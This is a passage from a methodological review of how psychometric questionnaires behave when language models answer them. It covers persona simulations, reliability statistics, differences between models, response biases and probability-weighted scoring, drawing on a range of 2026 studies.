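Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined this for "I don't like changes" by having 31 models answer 20 times for each of 30 of the employees. The employees' own answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. A model's repeated answers for one persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21, while the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55. The corresponding variances are about 0.04 and 0.30, so nearly nine-tenths of the variation in the models' answers came from differences between personas.

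Much of that came from a single line of the profile, the employee's rating of how relevant the changes were to them. The models answered as if anyone who found the changes irrelevant must dislike change. Their answers correlated with this rating at −0.72, on average, compared with −0.14 in the full human sample. The rating therefore accounts for about half of the variation between personas and about 2% of the variation between people.

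A shared cause this strong is enough to make items correlate substantially. If two items each correlate at −0.72 with the relevance rating and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.52. With the human figure of −0.14, they would correlate at 0.02. The formula counts the rating's influence as signal, but that influence has little to do with what the employees think. The models' answers to "I don't like changes" correlated at only 0.05 with the answers of the people they were simulating.

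More variation would not have helped if it still followed the relevance rating. Gemini 3 Flash's answers to this item varied more between personas than the employees' answers did, with a standard deviation of 0.95, but they correlated at −0.94 with the relevance rating. One employee rated the relevance of the changes 9 out of 10 but reported the strongest dislike of change in the group, a 4. Gemini answered 2 for her nineteen times and 1 once.

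The researchers analysed only this item in such detail, so the relevance rating may matter less for other items. They also ran an experiment on the whole survey, in which they switched personas between manager and non-manager, kept the rest of each profile the same and asked all the questions again. On average, scores on the twelve subscales moved by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, almost always in the direction of the human difference. This is close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. But the simulated answers vary much less overall, so being a manager accounts for a larger share of the variation than it does in people.

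Real employees' profiles predict their answers poorly. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a regression fitted to 163 other employees predicted each person's answers from the same profile fields. It did only 1.0% better than using the answer frequencies of those 163 people. A model that draws firm conclusions from a profile will therefore produce answers that are consistent with each other but don't match the person's.

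The profile may not be the only cause. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may also settle on a number early in the conversation, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it for items with similar wording. They tried splitting the survey into separate conversations, but they haven't published alphas for that version, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A habit of agreeing with everything can also make items correlate, but it is unlikely to explain the correlations in two of the four scales. The scales on attitudes towards change and engagement with change contain thirteen reversed items. Before the researchers flipped the scores for these items, they correlated negatively with the ordinary items in all 31 models that answered repeatedly, at −0.52 on average. Uniform agreement would have pushed this correlation upwards. The scales on work performance and work engagement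 have no reversed items, so they can't be checked this way.

### The pilot runs, in which correlations fell

In the main study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told the models to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust their answers to look good. They added this instruction because, in pilot runs without it, several models mostly answered 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, and both the standard deviations and the correlations between items fell.

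The formula explains both this result and the main one. Suppose one persona would have answered 4 to several related items and another would have answered 2. If the model moves both personas' answers to the midpoint, 3, the difference that made the items correlate disappears. The occasional 2 or 4 that remains is noise unless it depends on the persona. So the signal shrank more than the noise in the pilot, but less than the noise in the main study.

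The pilot is also evidence against the researchers' own explanation, because the answers became less variable and less consistent at the same time. The researchers give no figures for the pilot, so readers can't tell how far the correlations fell or how many models were affected.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the answers more varied by telling six models to use the extremes of the scale, vary their answers as a real person would, and not be too consistent. The standard deviation of a persona's answers across the 68 items rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human figure of 1.19. But the similarity between the models' pattern of correlations and the human pattern fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees had almost no effect on either measure.

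This experiment provides little evidence about whether the instruction reduced the excess consistency. The similarity score compares which correlations are high and which are low, so it stays the same if all of them rise or fall together. The experiment does suggest that a model's answers can spread more widely without better reflecting which items belong together.

### Reporting the variance beside the correlation

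A high alpha can come from items that have a lot in common or from items with very little noise, and alpha alone doesn't show which. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reporting the average correlation and the average item variance together.

The researchers simulated a 2005 survey in which 270 working Americans aged 25 to 45 described their attitudes to retirement on seven-point scales. One model, Qwen3-14B, answered as a similar group of people taken from a large American survey, in three versions. In the first, the model knew only each person's age, gender and country. In the second, it also knew their income, education, marital status and employment. In the third, it also had several hundred of the person's answers to other survey questions. Each cell in the table gives the average correlation between the items of a scale, then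 their average variance.

| | Three facts | Seven facts | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the future | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 1.21 |
| Knowledge of retirement planning | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 1.15 |
| Tolerance of financial risk | 0.05 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 1.26 | 0.29 / 1.19 |
| Retirement saving | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 1.32 | 0.78 / 1.85 |

Multiplying the two numbers in a cell gives a rough estimate of the signal, and the rest of the variance is noise. For the items about thinking about the future, the signal is 0.01 and the noise 0.12 with three facts, 0.16 and 0.49 with seven, and 0.18 and 1.03 with survey answers. Going from three facts to seven made the noise about four times as large, but the signal grew by a much larger factor, so the correlation rose. Adding the survey answers doubled the noise and barely changed the signal, so the correlation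 fell even though the answers varied nearly twice as much.

The three-fact group is close to a set of repeated runs. Everyone in it is American, and there are only 21 ages and two genders, so the 270 simulated people have at most 42 different descriptions. Many rows therefore differ only through random sampling. On the scale about the future, the ten most common sets of answers accounted for 88% of this group. The group's low correlation is very weak evidence about whether the model can relate these items to one another, and the correlation of 0.25 that the same model reached with seven facts suggests that it can.

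The seven-fact group resembles the Lithuanian employees. Its alphas nearly match those of the original survey (0.71 against 0.75 for thinking about the future, and 0.81 against 0.83 for risk tolerance). When the simulations are based on hundreds of a person's survey answers instead, these alphas drop to 0.55 and 0.60. Garzón and colleagues argue that the seven-fact group's close match is misleading, because its items rise and fall closely together over a narrow range, which they take as a sign of stereotyped answers. Judged by alpha alone, the seven facts would seem to produce the better simulation.

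The argument works fairly well for thinking about the future, where 267 simulated people given seven facts produced only 151 different sets of answers, while 270 given survey answers produced 244. It doesn't work for risk tolerance, which the researchers present as a similar case. The seven-fact group has the higher correlation on that scale, but a narrower range of answers isn't the reason, because its items vary slightly more than the other group's and the two groups produced almost equally diverse sets of answers.

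It is also unclear which group is closer to real people. Garzón and colleagues didn't have the individual answers from the 2005 survey, so they couldn't compare the item variances with human ones. The published human alpha for thinking about the future implies an average correlation of about 0.33, higher than in any simulated group. By that measure, the answers of the group with survey answers are too noisy.

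The two numbers can therefore show whether signal or noise changed between conditions, but not what the signal is. Identifying the signal for the Lithuanian employees required repeated answers for each persona and a comparison with the real person's answer. Researchers who report item variances for value questionnaires should also calculate them before centring, because centring can make constant answers appear to vary.

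## Correlations across models that hardly differ

The simulated employees differed mainly because each had a different profile. Language models can differ from one another without profiles, so some researchers treat each model as a respondent. But developers train their models towards similar ends, and Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, see a tacit consensus among them about how an assistant should behave. A trait that every model has to the same degree can't produce a correlation across models, even if the trait is real.

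Two groups of researchers used this design in 2026. One found that models hardly differ in personality, and the other measured two dimensions on which models clearly differ. Both studied personality or self-description, not values, but the same problems can arise with value items.

### 244 models and one shared pull

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, studied the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They first checked the items of five questionnaires and found that items written for people did not suit language models, although items adapted for the models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, correlating with one another at 0.92 or higher.

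These findings are compatible, even though a narrow range often lowers correlations, because a correlation across models ignores whatever the models have in common. If all 244 models call themselves kind and deny being anxious, the gap between those two scores adds to the total variance, but subtracting each score's average removes it. The correlation depends only on how much of the remaining 3% of the variance the traits share.

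Suppose a pull towards desirable answers raises all of a model's scores by the same amount (counting low neuroticism as a high score), and each trait also varies a little on its own. If the pull has a standard deviation of 0.10 points across models, and each trait's own part has one of 0.03, two traits correlate at

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.03²) = 0.92.

The models would differ by only about a tenth of a point, yet the traits would be almost indistinguishable from one another. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found some evidence that alignment training shifts scores towards desirable traits. If training shifts some models further than others, scores on all the traits move together across models.

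The other 97% of the variance can't all be random noise. If it were, each trait score would have to average about 370 answers for two traits to correlate at 0.92, and even a 300-item Big Five questionnaire has only about 60 items per trait. Much of it therefore probably comes from differences between items or traits that all the models share, unless the researchers had already corrected the correlations for noise.

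Small differences between models can still be reliable. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The models differed by a statistically significant amount on 19 of 20 dimensions, even though they shared a broadly considerate profile. A significance test compares the differences between models with the variation between runs, which was very small in this study. If a model's score moves by 0.02 points from run to run, a difference of 0.1 between two models is easy to detect.

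Shao and colleagues also measured attitudes that are closer to values. Some of the largest differences between models were in support for some groups dominating others and in opposition to equality. Kimi-K2 scored highest on both and was involved in most of the strongest contrasts between pairs of models. With only nine models, one such model can largely determine a correlation.

### Desirable answers, or one end of the scale?

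The shared pull may have little to do with looking good. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which roughly half the items are reversed. They describe each answer as

answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise,

with a plus for ordinary items and a minus for reversed ones. The bias is a respondent's tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says.

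For each respondent, the researchers averaged the ordinary and the reversed items separately, without flipping the reversed scores. A trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and a bias pushes them in the same direction, so their covariance across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation between the averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. If ρ is this correlation, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the stable differences between respondents, or 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

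Five of the 56 models each answered all 300 items with a single number. Their answers contain no information about personality, but the number differed between models, so including these models raises the correlations across models. Without them, the correlations were still positive, between 0.55 and 0.74.

Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 scales and behavioural tasks. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. When half the items were reversed, the average correlation was near zero and alpha was sometimes negative. A high alpha across models may therefore mean only that the scale has few reversed items.

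Giving socially desirable answers would not produce this pattern. A model that answered as a calm person would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", which this analysis counts as a trait. A general tendency to agree doesn't explain the pattern either, since some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. However, most of the models in the sample were small open ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more biased than people on most measures.

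If half the items for each trait in the 244-model study were reversed, this bias would cancel out of the scores, and a pull towards desirable answers would better explain why the traits merged. If few items were reversed, either could have produced the correlations.

This check is impossible with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has no reversed items. Centring removes any bias that affects every item equally, but it works less well for models that already answer near the top of the scale.

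### Looking for items on which models disagree

If standard questionnaires leave little variation between models, researchers can look for items that leave more. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models the items of 45 questionnaires under several prompts. One prompt left open who was answering, which in effect asked the model to answer as itself. Another told it to answer as a typical human. For each item, the researchers calculated

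variance ratio = variance across models when answering as themselves / variance across models when simulating a human.

The typical variance was 0.87 when models answered as themselves and 0.34 when they simulated humans. The researchers reason that models represent people in much the same way but differ in how they describe themselves. They therefore take a high ratio of the first variance to the second as a sign that self-presentation matters for that item.

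Two items from a Schwartz questionnaire, "I seek out pleasure in life" (15.8) and "I value my creativity and individuality" (13.0), were among the twenty with the highest ratios. The models may answer these items differently without differing in their values. One model may reject the first item because it doesn't claim to feel pleasure, while another answers as if it feels pleasure. If the same reluctance affects the second item, the two items will correlate across models. The values behind them, hedonism and self-direction, lie close together on the Schwartz circle, so a researcher could easily mistake this correlation for evidence of value structure.

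A high ratio also doesn't guarantee much variation. If 49 of 50 models give the same answer for a typical human and the other's answer differs by one point, the variance is 0.02. A variance of only 0.32 when the models answer as themselves then gives a ratio of 16. Some of the variance is sampling noise, because each model answered each item once at temperature 1.0. Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts, and the models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases.

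Most of the questionnaires also shared one dimension. When the researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score, this dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in those scores. Models high on it tended to endorse statements about inner experience and to reject socially desirable ones. The association with social desirability was the stronger of the two. Plisiecki and colleagues, like Zierahn and colleagues, therefore found that much of the variation between models is common to traits that the questionnaires are meant to separate.

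Such scores can be based on very little data. Only two models answered every item on one of the 45 questionnaires, which was about coping with stress, so a single dimension explained 100% of the variance. That result is mathematically inevitable with two models and is not evidence of a stable structure.

### An inventory built from the models' own answers

In a follow-up study, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data, split the main dimension in two, and built a 24-item scale for each part. The first, here called the distress scale, covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and a few socially risky claims, such as wanting power. The second, here called the warmth scale, covers warmth, absorption in stories, inner speech and a sense of meaning.

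The researchers chose the scored items for correlating strongly with one dimension and weakly with the other, not for their variance ratios. The ratios depended heavily on wording. Recalculated ratios correlated with the originals at 0.54 for the same sentences, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new items on the same theme. The ratio for one sentence therefore poorly predicts how much models will disagree on the topic.

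To check that scores reflected more than the wording of particular items, the researchers wrote each item in three forms. One original item, "Unable to relax", was paraphrased as "I find it hard to relax", and its third form was "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong." They gave all three forms to the 41 original models still available. Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across forms that shared no text, compared with 0.27 between different scales. Scores on the original items correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier.

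They then selected the best version of each item and tested the resulting inventory on 206 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Of these, 82 were base models, 101 were finished assistants and 23 came from intermediate stages of post-training. Alphas were lower across the 183 models with enough valid answers. For each alpha, the table also shows the average correlation between items that it implies and the alpha that three items with that correlation would have.

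| | Items | Alpha | Average correlation | Alpha with three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Schwartz value, in people | 3 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Distress, 41 models | 24 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Warmth, 41 models | 24 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.16–0.27 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Distress, 183 models | 24 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Warmth, 183 models | 24 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The items on these scales correlate less with each other than the items for a typical value do in people, but the scales are reliable because they are long. A researcher who measured warmth with three items, as the Portrait Values Questionnaire does for each value, could get an alpha below 0.4 and conclude that there was nothing to measure.

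The high alphas are not strong evidence on their own, because only four of the 24 items on each scale are reversed. Suppose models differed only in their preference for high or low numbers, and this made ordinary items correlate at 0.61, the average that Meyer and colleagues found. A scale with 20 ordinary and four reversed items would then have an alpha of about 0.89. The comparison between 0.84 and 0.27 is much better evidence. If models differed only in this preference, a model's distress score on one form would predict its warmth and distress scores on another form equally well.

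Distress and warmth are less clearly separate in the open-weight models. Their scores correlate at 0.36, which falls to 0.03 after the researchers adjust for agreement with contradictory statements, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". But the adjustment relies on only four items. In a factor model that allows for noise but not for this agreement, the two dimensions correlate at 0.83, close to the 0.92 at which four of the Big Five merged. Among the base models alone, the two scales did not separate.

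Post-training appears to have created some of these differences. In the same data, the post-trained version scored higher on warmth than its base model in 62 of 67 pairs. The average rise was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distress rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Larger models scored lower on distress among post-trained models but not among base models, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Some of the rise in warmth may come from how the models were tested, because the base models could only output valid numbers while the post-trained models answered through their usual chat format.

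### Models at the floor

Some models reject almost every statement about distress. Among the 41 models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores scored 0.19 on these items when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a human, or about 2.1 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The quarter with the highest scores barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The low scorers can evidently predict how a person would answer but don't answer that way as themselves.

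This is a floor effect, and it is stronger in an earlier set of 226 distress items. The twelve lowest-scoring models averaged 0.07 on those items when answering as themselves and 0.41 when answering as a human. On a five-point scale scored from 0 to 1, an average of 0.07 means that at least 72% of the answers were the lowest option.

Models that score near the bottom of the scale strengthen the correlations across the full set of models. Six of the 41 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, have distress scores between 0.09 and 0.17, while the highest score is 0.59. These six account for about half of the variance between models, as calculated from the published scores. They reject nearly every item on the scale, which makes the items correlate with each other across models. A study of only the most guarded models would have far less variation and could find much lower correlations,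 even if every model behaved exactly as it did here.

Refusals are a related problem. In the study of 41 models, 1.2% of answers were missing, and Plisiecki and colleagues filled each gap with the item's average. Filling so few gaps hardly affects the correlations, but it can raise a guarded model's score. If a model averages 0.10 on the 20 items it answers and refuses four others, filling those four with the average distress score of 0.36 raises its overall average to 0.14. Among the open-weight models, 6.9% of answers were missing, and the researchers left 23 models unscored. All 23 had been through post-training, so the exclusions were not random.

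Shao and colleagues treated missing answers as a finding. After repeated attempts, 13.3% of their items still had no valid answer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was 27% for items about loyalty but below 3.4% for those about dominance. Filling these gaps with averages would have made the models look more alike on the topics where they differ in whether they answer.

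### Missing traits or the wrong items?

Researchers disagree about why human questionnaires work badly across models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, argue that models lack what the questionnaires measure. They compare models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and find that the answers don't fully meet any of them. Plisiecki and colleagues blame the choice of questions. They point to a known mistake in cross-cultural psychology, imposing a questionnaire that works in one population on another. On this view, the failures show only that researchers looked for the wrong patterns.

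The 3% figure doesn't settle this, because all 244 models could have a trait to the same degree, but it does show that the questionnaire is a poor tool for comparing models. The result for the adapted items is more informative. Zierahn and colleagues had already replaced wording that didn't suit language models, and the models still hardly differed, which is evidence against blaming the wording alone. The five human traits could still be the wrong dimensions, and Zierahn and colleagues also call for evaluations developed specifically for language models.

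The inventory shows that models differ in stable ways when asked about the right things, but these differences in self-description needn't be differences in character. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the answers as policies shaped by training, and they leave open whether a model that denies distress also behaves differently. They note that another instrument built for language models was highly reliable when tested on 25 of them, but largely failed to predict open-ended behaviour.

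They suggest that human traits don't stand out because training has made assistants so uniform. If so, training that produced lasting differences between models could make human-like patterns appear. One could test this by training copies of one model to differ in a single trait by known amounts and giving them all the same questionnaire. The value anchors that Rozen and colleagues used did something similar, but a prompt assigns a role for only one conversation and may not have the same effect as training.

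For values, the closest evidence comes from Value Portrait, a 2025 benchmark that Didenko and colleagues describe in a comparison of value tests. It contains 520 possible replies to real people's questions, and a model rates how similar each reply is to its own thoughts. The scoring uses replies that correlate with a Schwartz questionnaire. Across 44 models, alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. The scores were centred, so a uniform preference for high numbers can't explain these alphas.

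These alphas also depend on the number of items. The benchmark uses 549 correlations between replies and ten values, or about 55 replies per value if they are evenly spread. With 55 items, an alpha of 0.96 implies an average correlation between items of 0.30, but an alpha of 0.76 implies only 0.05. Three items that correlated as weakly as those for tradition would have an alpha of about 0.15.

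## Scoring the probabilities of the answers instead of the answer chosen

A language model that answers 5 to an item every time may give that answer a probability of 95% under one prompt and 60% under another. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can capture this difference by averaging the answer options, weighting each by its probability, and recording this expected score instead of the chosen answer. This is the simplest of the proposed remedies for answers that barely vary, because the questionnaire doesn't change.

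### From probabilities to a score

The researcher presents one item with its scale and ends the prompt where the answer should come, for example with "Answer:". A single pass through the model then gives a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher keeps only the tokens that stand for permitted answers and divides their probabilities by the total, so that they sum to one. If *p*ₖ is the rescaled probability of answer *k*, then

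expected score = the sum of *k* × *p*ₖ over all permitted answers.

Suppose a model gives "5" a probability of 0.57 and "4" a probability of 0.38, with the remaining 0.05 on tokens that aren't answers. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the expected score is 4.60.

The table shows two items under three prompts. In each case, the rest of the probability is on "4".

| | Item A: probability of "5" | Item A: expected score | Item B: probability of "5" | Item B: expected score |
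|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.95 | 4.95 | 0.90 | 4.90 |
| Second prompt | 0.80 | 4.80 | 0.70 | 4.70 |
| Third prompt | 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.55 | 4.55 |

The most probable answer is 5 in all six cases. If the researcher records the chosen answers, both items are constant, so their correlation is undefined. But the expected scores correlate at 0.99.

Three prompts are too few to show whether the items measure the same value, because two unrelated items with normally distributed scores would reach a correlation this high about one time in twenty. The example shows only that the probabilities can contain information about how two items vary together when the chosen answers contain none.

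Drawing answers at random at temperature 1 would recover some of this information, but it would add a lot of noise that expected scores don't have. Suppose a study used many prompts, a third of them like each of these three, and drew one answer per item for each prompt. The correlation would be only about 0.11, because most of the variation would come from the random draws.

For the same reason, scoring the probabilities can't help a study whose rows are repeated runs of one prompt. The probabilities are the same in every run, apart from small numerical differences, so the expected scores are too. The method needs rows that differ in something like the prompt, persona or model. It also works best when each item has its own conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

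Researchers used this kind of score before they applied it to questionnaires about values. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, has a language model grade texts such as summaries. Its developers noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated the grades. The grades therefore varied little, which could lower their correlation with human judgements, so the developers weighted each possible grade by its probability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* credits its version of the formula to Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave human personality questionnaires to 18 language models.

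### How researchers used the probabilities in 2026

Only seven of the models in the study of 25 models returned probabilities, so its main scores are averages of 30 runs at temperature 1. For those seven models, the averages correlated at 0.999 with the expected scores, which have no sampling noise. This correlation compares two ways of scoring the same answers and doesn't directly measure correlations between items, but it does indicate how noisy the answers were. It implies that the sampling variance of a single run is only about 6% of the variance in the scores, so even one run would have correlated with the expected scores at about 0.97.

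Averaging 30 runs worked so well because the differences in score were large compared with the sampling noise. In the three-prompt example, the differences are small, so an average of 30 runs would correlate with item A's expected score at only 0.90.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) described government actions that restrict a right and asked models to rate each from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They rescaled the probabilities of the five digits. For models that didn't provide probabilities, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and used the share of each digit instead.

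Samway and colleagues also had the models reply in free text and had another model place these replies on the same scale. For some models, the two methods gave quite different results. The researchers compared the methods using a measure of the whole distribution of answers, because different distributions can have the same average. An expected score is such an average, so a model that is certain of 3 and a model split evenly between 1 and 5 both get 3.00.

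Probabilities can also separate two sources of variation. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements with four possible answers and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. They used 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format per condition. One pass per statement gave them both the expected position and its variance, so they could divide the total variance into two parts:

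total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the expected position between prompts.

Random sampling produces variation among answers to the same prompt, but a correlation over prompts requires variation between prompts. When the researchers simulated lower temperatures for the four largest models, the total variation stayed roughly the same, but more of it appeared as differences between prompts. They conclude that greedy decoding makes a model's uncertainty look like sensitivity to the prompt.

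Expected scores don't always vary more than chosen answers. If the probability of "5" is 55% under one prompt and 45% under another, with the rest on "4", the expected scores differ by 0.1 and the chosen answers by a full point. Using expected scores adds variation when the most probable answer stays the same, but reduces it when small shifts in probability change the model's answer.

How much the probabilities add also depends on the model. In the Gemma models, variation changed little with temperature, which Debevc and colleagues take as a possible sign of overconfidence from post-training. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the expected score is almost the same as the score of the chosen answer. The Qwen models kept more of their uncertainty, so their probabilities should add more information.

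In Lin (2026), *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, the rows are people. Eleven open models read interviews with 189 people and rated eight symptoms of depression for each, from 0 to 3. Lin combined the models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". From the answer probabilities alone, one can calculate how well two sampled runs of the same rater would agree:

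expected correlation between two runs = variance of expected totals between people / (that variance + average sampling variance of a person's total).

This is the same formula for signal and noise, with random sampling as the only noise. Before sampling any answers, a researcher can use it to check whether they would be usable. For item A in the example, it gives 0.12, so the answers from two runs over the same prompts would correlate only weakly.

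Raters with a higher expected correlation between runs were better at identifying the people who reported depression. Lin also calculated Cronbach's alpha from the expected scores. Its median was 0.91, but it was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model can apply one general impression of a person to all eight symptoms even if that impression is wrong, so a high alpha is no better evidence of accuracy with expected scores than with ordinary answers.

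### Do expected scores change the correlations?

No published study seems to have calculated the correlations between the same value items twice, once from chosen answers and once from expected scores. The closest comparisons use an outside measure.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini grade 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4. They compared the grades with expert panels' average scores for the departments that submitted the articles. Probability-weighted grades correlated more strongly with the experts' averages than the most probable grades did. Probability weighting did best of all the methods tested in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles.

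In the second comparison, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025, *Judging It, Washing It*) had a model grade the climate reports of about 1,400 European companies from 1 to 5. Probability-weighted grades separated companies on an independent list of climate leaders from the rest better than the model's chosen grades did. Most of the weighted grades were still close to whole numbers, because the model nearly always put almost all the probability on one answer.

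In the depression study, replacing the expected score with the most probable answer changed a median of just 4% of the decisions about who might be depressed. But these decisions depend only on whether a total reaches 10, so the scores could have changed more than the decisions did.

These results make it plausible that expected scores would improve correlations between value items, since a less noisy score should correlate better with anything related to it. They don't show how large the improvement would be. Articles, companies and patients also probably vary more than a model's answers about its own values do from prompt to prompt.

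Researchers can lose the benefit by rounding expected scores to whole numbers, as in the workplace survey. Rounding the six scores in the example would turn all of them back into 5.

For some research questions, it is better to score the chosen answer. Debevc and colleagues measured how often a model's answers to separate statements pointed in the same political direction. They used the most probable answers because changing the temperature makes the probabilities sharper or flatter, which changes expected scores but not which answer is most probable. Without a persona, the largest Gemma model's answers pointed left on 71% of the economic statements, compared with 50% for a model that ignores what the statements say. This is evidence of consistent answers, and it doesn't require any answer to vary between prompts.

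### Differences that have nothing to do with values

An expected score reflects everything that affects the probability of an answer token, including a preference for certain digits or positions. Such a preference can make unrelated items correlate, as it can with written answers. If the third prompt in the example made the model less likely to write "5" regardless of the item, that alone could have produced the correlation of 0.99.

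This kind of bias can be large, as on the Political Compass Test, where a model that always picks the first option in the usual order scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. To counter this, Debevc and colleagues used four versions of each question, with the labels reversed, the answer keys reversed, both reversed or neither. Averaging over the four cancels a preference for a position or a key, but not a tendency to agree with everything.

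Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". For a typical model, the share of people identified as possibly depressed changed by 21 percentage points, although the interviews and symptom descriptions were the same. One could similarly number the Portrait Values Questionnaire's answers both ways, with 1 meaning "not like me at all" in half the prompts and "very much like me" in the other half.

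Very small differences in probability are also a problem, because a correlation does not depend on their overall size. If the probability of "5" were a hundred times closer to 1 in every case, item A's probabilities would be 0.9995, 0.998 and 0.996. The expected scores of the two items would still correlate at 0.99, but it is much less clear that differences this small mean anything.

Some differences in expected scores are numerical noise. When Lin reran a sample of prompts in different batches, the median change in the expected total was only 0.003 points on a 24-point scale, but the largest was 0.68. A commercial service gave less stable results. Thelwall and Yang show five identical requests to grade one article. Four of the replies had the same text, a score of 3, but the probability of a 4 was 18% in two of them and 8% in the other two. The expected scores differed by 0.10, which is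 not much less than some of the differences between prompts in the example. Researchers can check for this noise by getting the probabilities for each prompt several times and comparing the differences between repeats with the differences between prompts.

Other small differences may come from the wording of the item. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, point out that the raw probability of a sentence partly reflects how common its words are. They also cite evidence that models do worse on some language tasks when asked directly than when researchers compare probabilities, so the effect of word frequency isn't a reason to reject probabilities altogether. It also affects the digits on a rating scale less than full sentences. Researchers who score a whole written reply must also choose whether to sum or average over its tokens. In *Human Psychometric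 Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, this choice changed some of the correlations with Schwartz questionnaires.

### When the probabilities are missing or misleading

Many services don't provide probabilities. In the spring of 2026, seven of the 25 models in the study returned them, and these came from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. None of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models did. A study that relied on probabilities alone would have left out many of the most widely used models.

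Other services show only the most probable tokens. The one that Thelwall and Yang used lists at most five, which is too few for a six-point scale. This often does little harm, since an unlisted answer can't be more probable than the last token on the list. In one of their examples, grade 1 is missing, but the fifth token has a probability of about three in a billion. The limit matters more when the probability is spread over many tokens, or when several of the five listed tokens aren't answers.

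The answer may also come later than the first token of a reply. In the same example, the model wrote "Score: 3*", and the digit was the fourth token. At the first position, "Score" had a probability of 77%, and the only digit on the list was "3", at 0.06%. A program that read the first position and rescaled the digit probabilities to add up to 100% would have given "3" the full 100%. Thelwall and Yang searched each reply for the first token that was a score, while Lin began the reply with "Answer:" so that the next token should be the rating.

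Rescaling also discards the probability that the model would refuse. Suppose a model gives "5" a probability of 2% and the opening words of a refusal 98%. After rescaling, its expected score is 5.00, the same as for a model that is certain to answer "5". Researchers can detect this by recording the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. In the depression study, the median total was at least 0.99 for nine of the eleven models, but 0.91 for gpt-oss 20B and 0.89 for Llama 3.2 1B. Models probably refuse more often when asked to rate their own values than when asked to rate somebody else's symptoms, so the total is even more important for value items.

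Models that reason before answering are harder to score. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write:

P(answer) = the sum of P(chain) × P(answer given that chain) over all chains.

If a model's chain of thought ends with 5 as the answer, the next token is "5" with probability close to 1. The expected score is then almost equal to the chosen answer, and the uncertainty is in which chain the model writes. DeepSeek R1 was among the seven models that returned probabilities, but probabilities read after a single chain would miss most of this uncertainty.

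Lin avoided the problem by leaving the reasoning section empty for one model and setting another to low reasoning effort. This gives usable probabilities, but people may seldom use the models this way. Debevc and colleagues found that models' political positions changed systematically when they wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. Probabilities taken without reasoning may therefore describe different answers from the ones users get.

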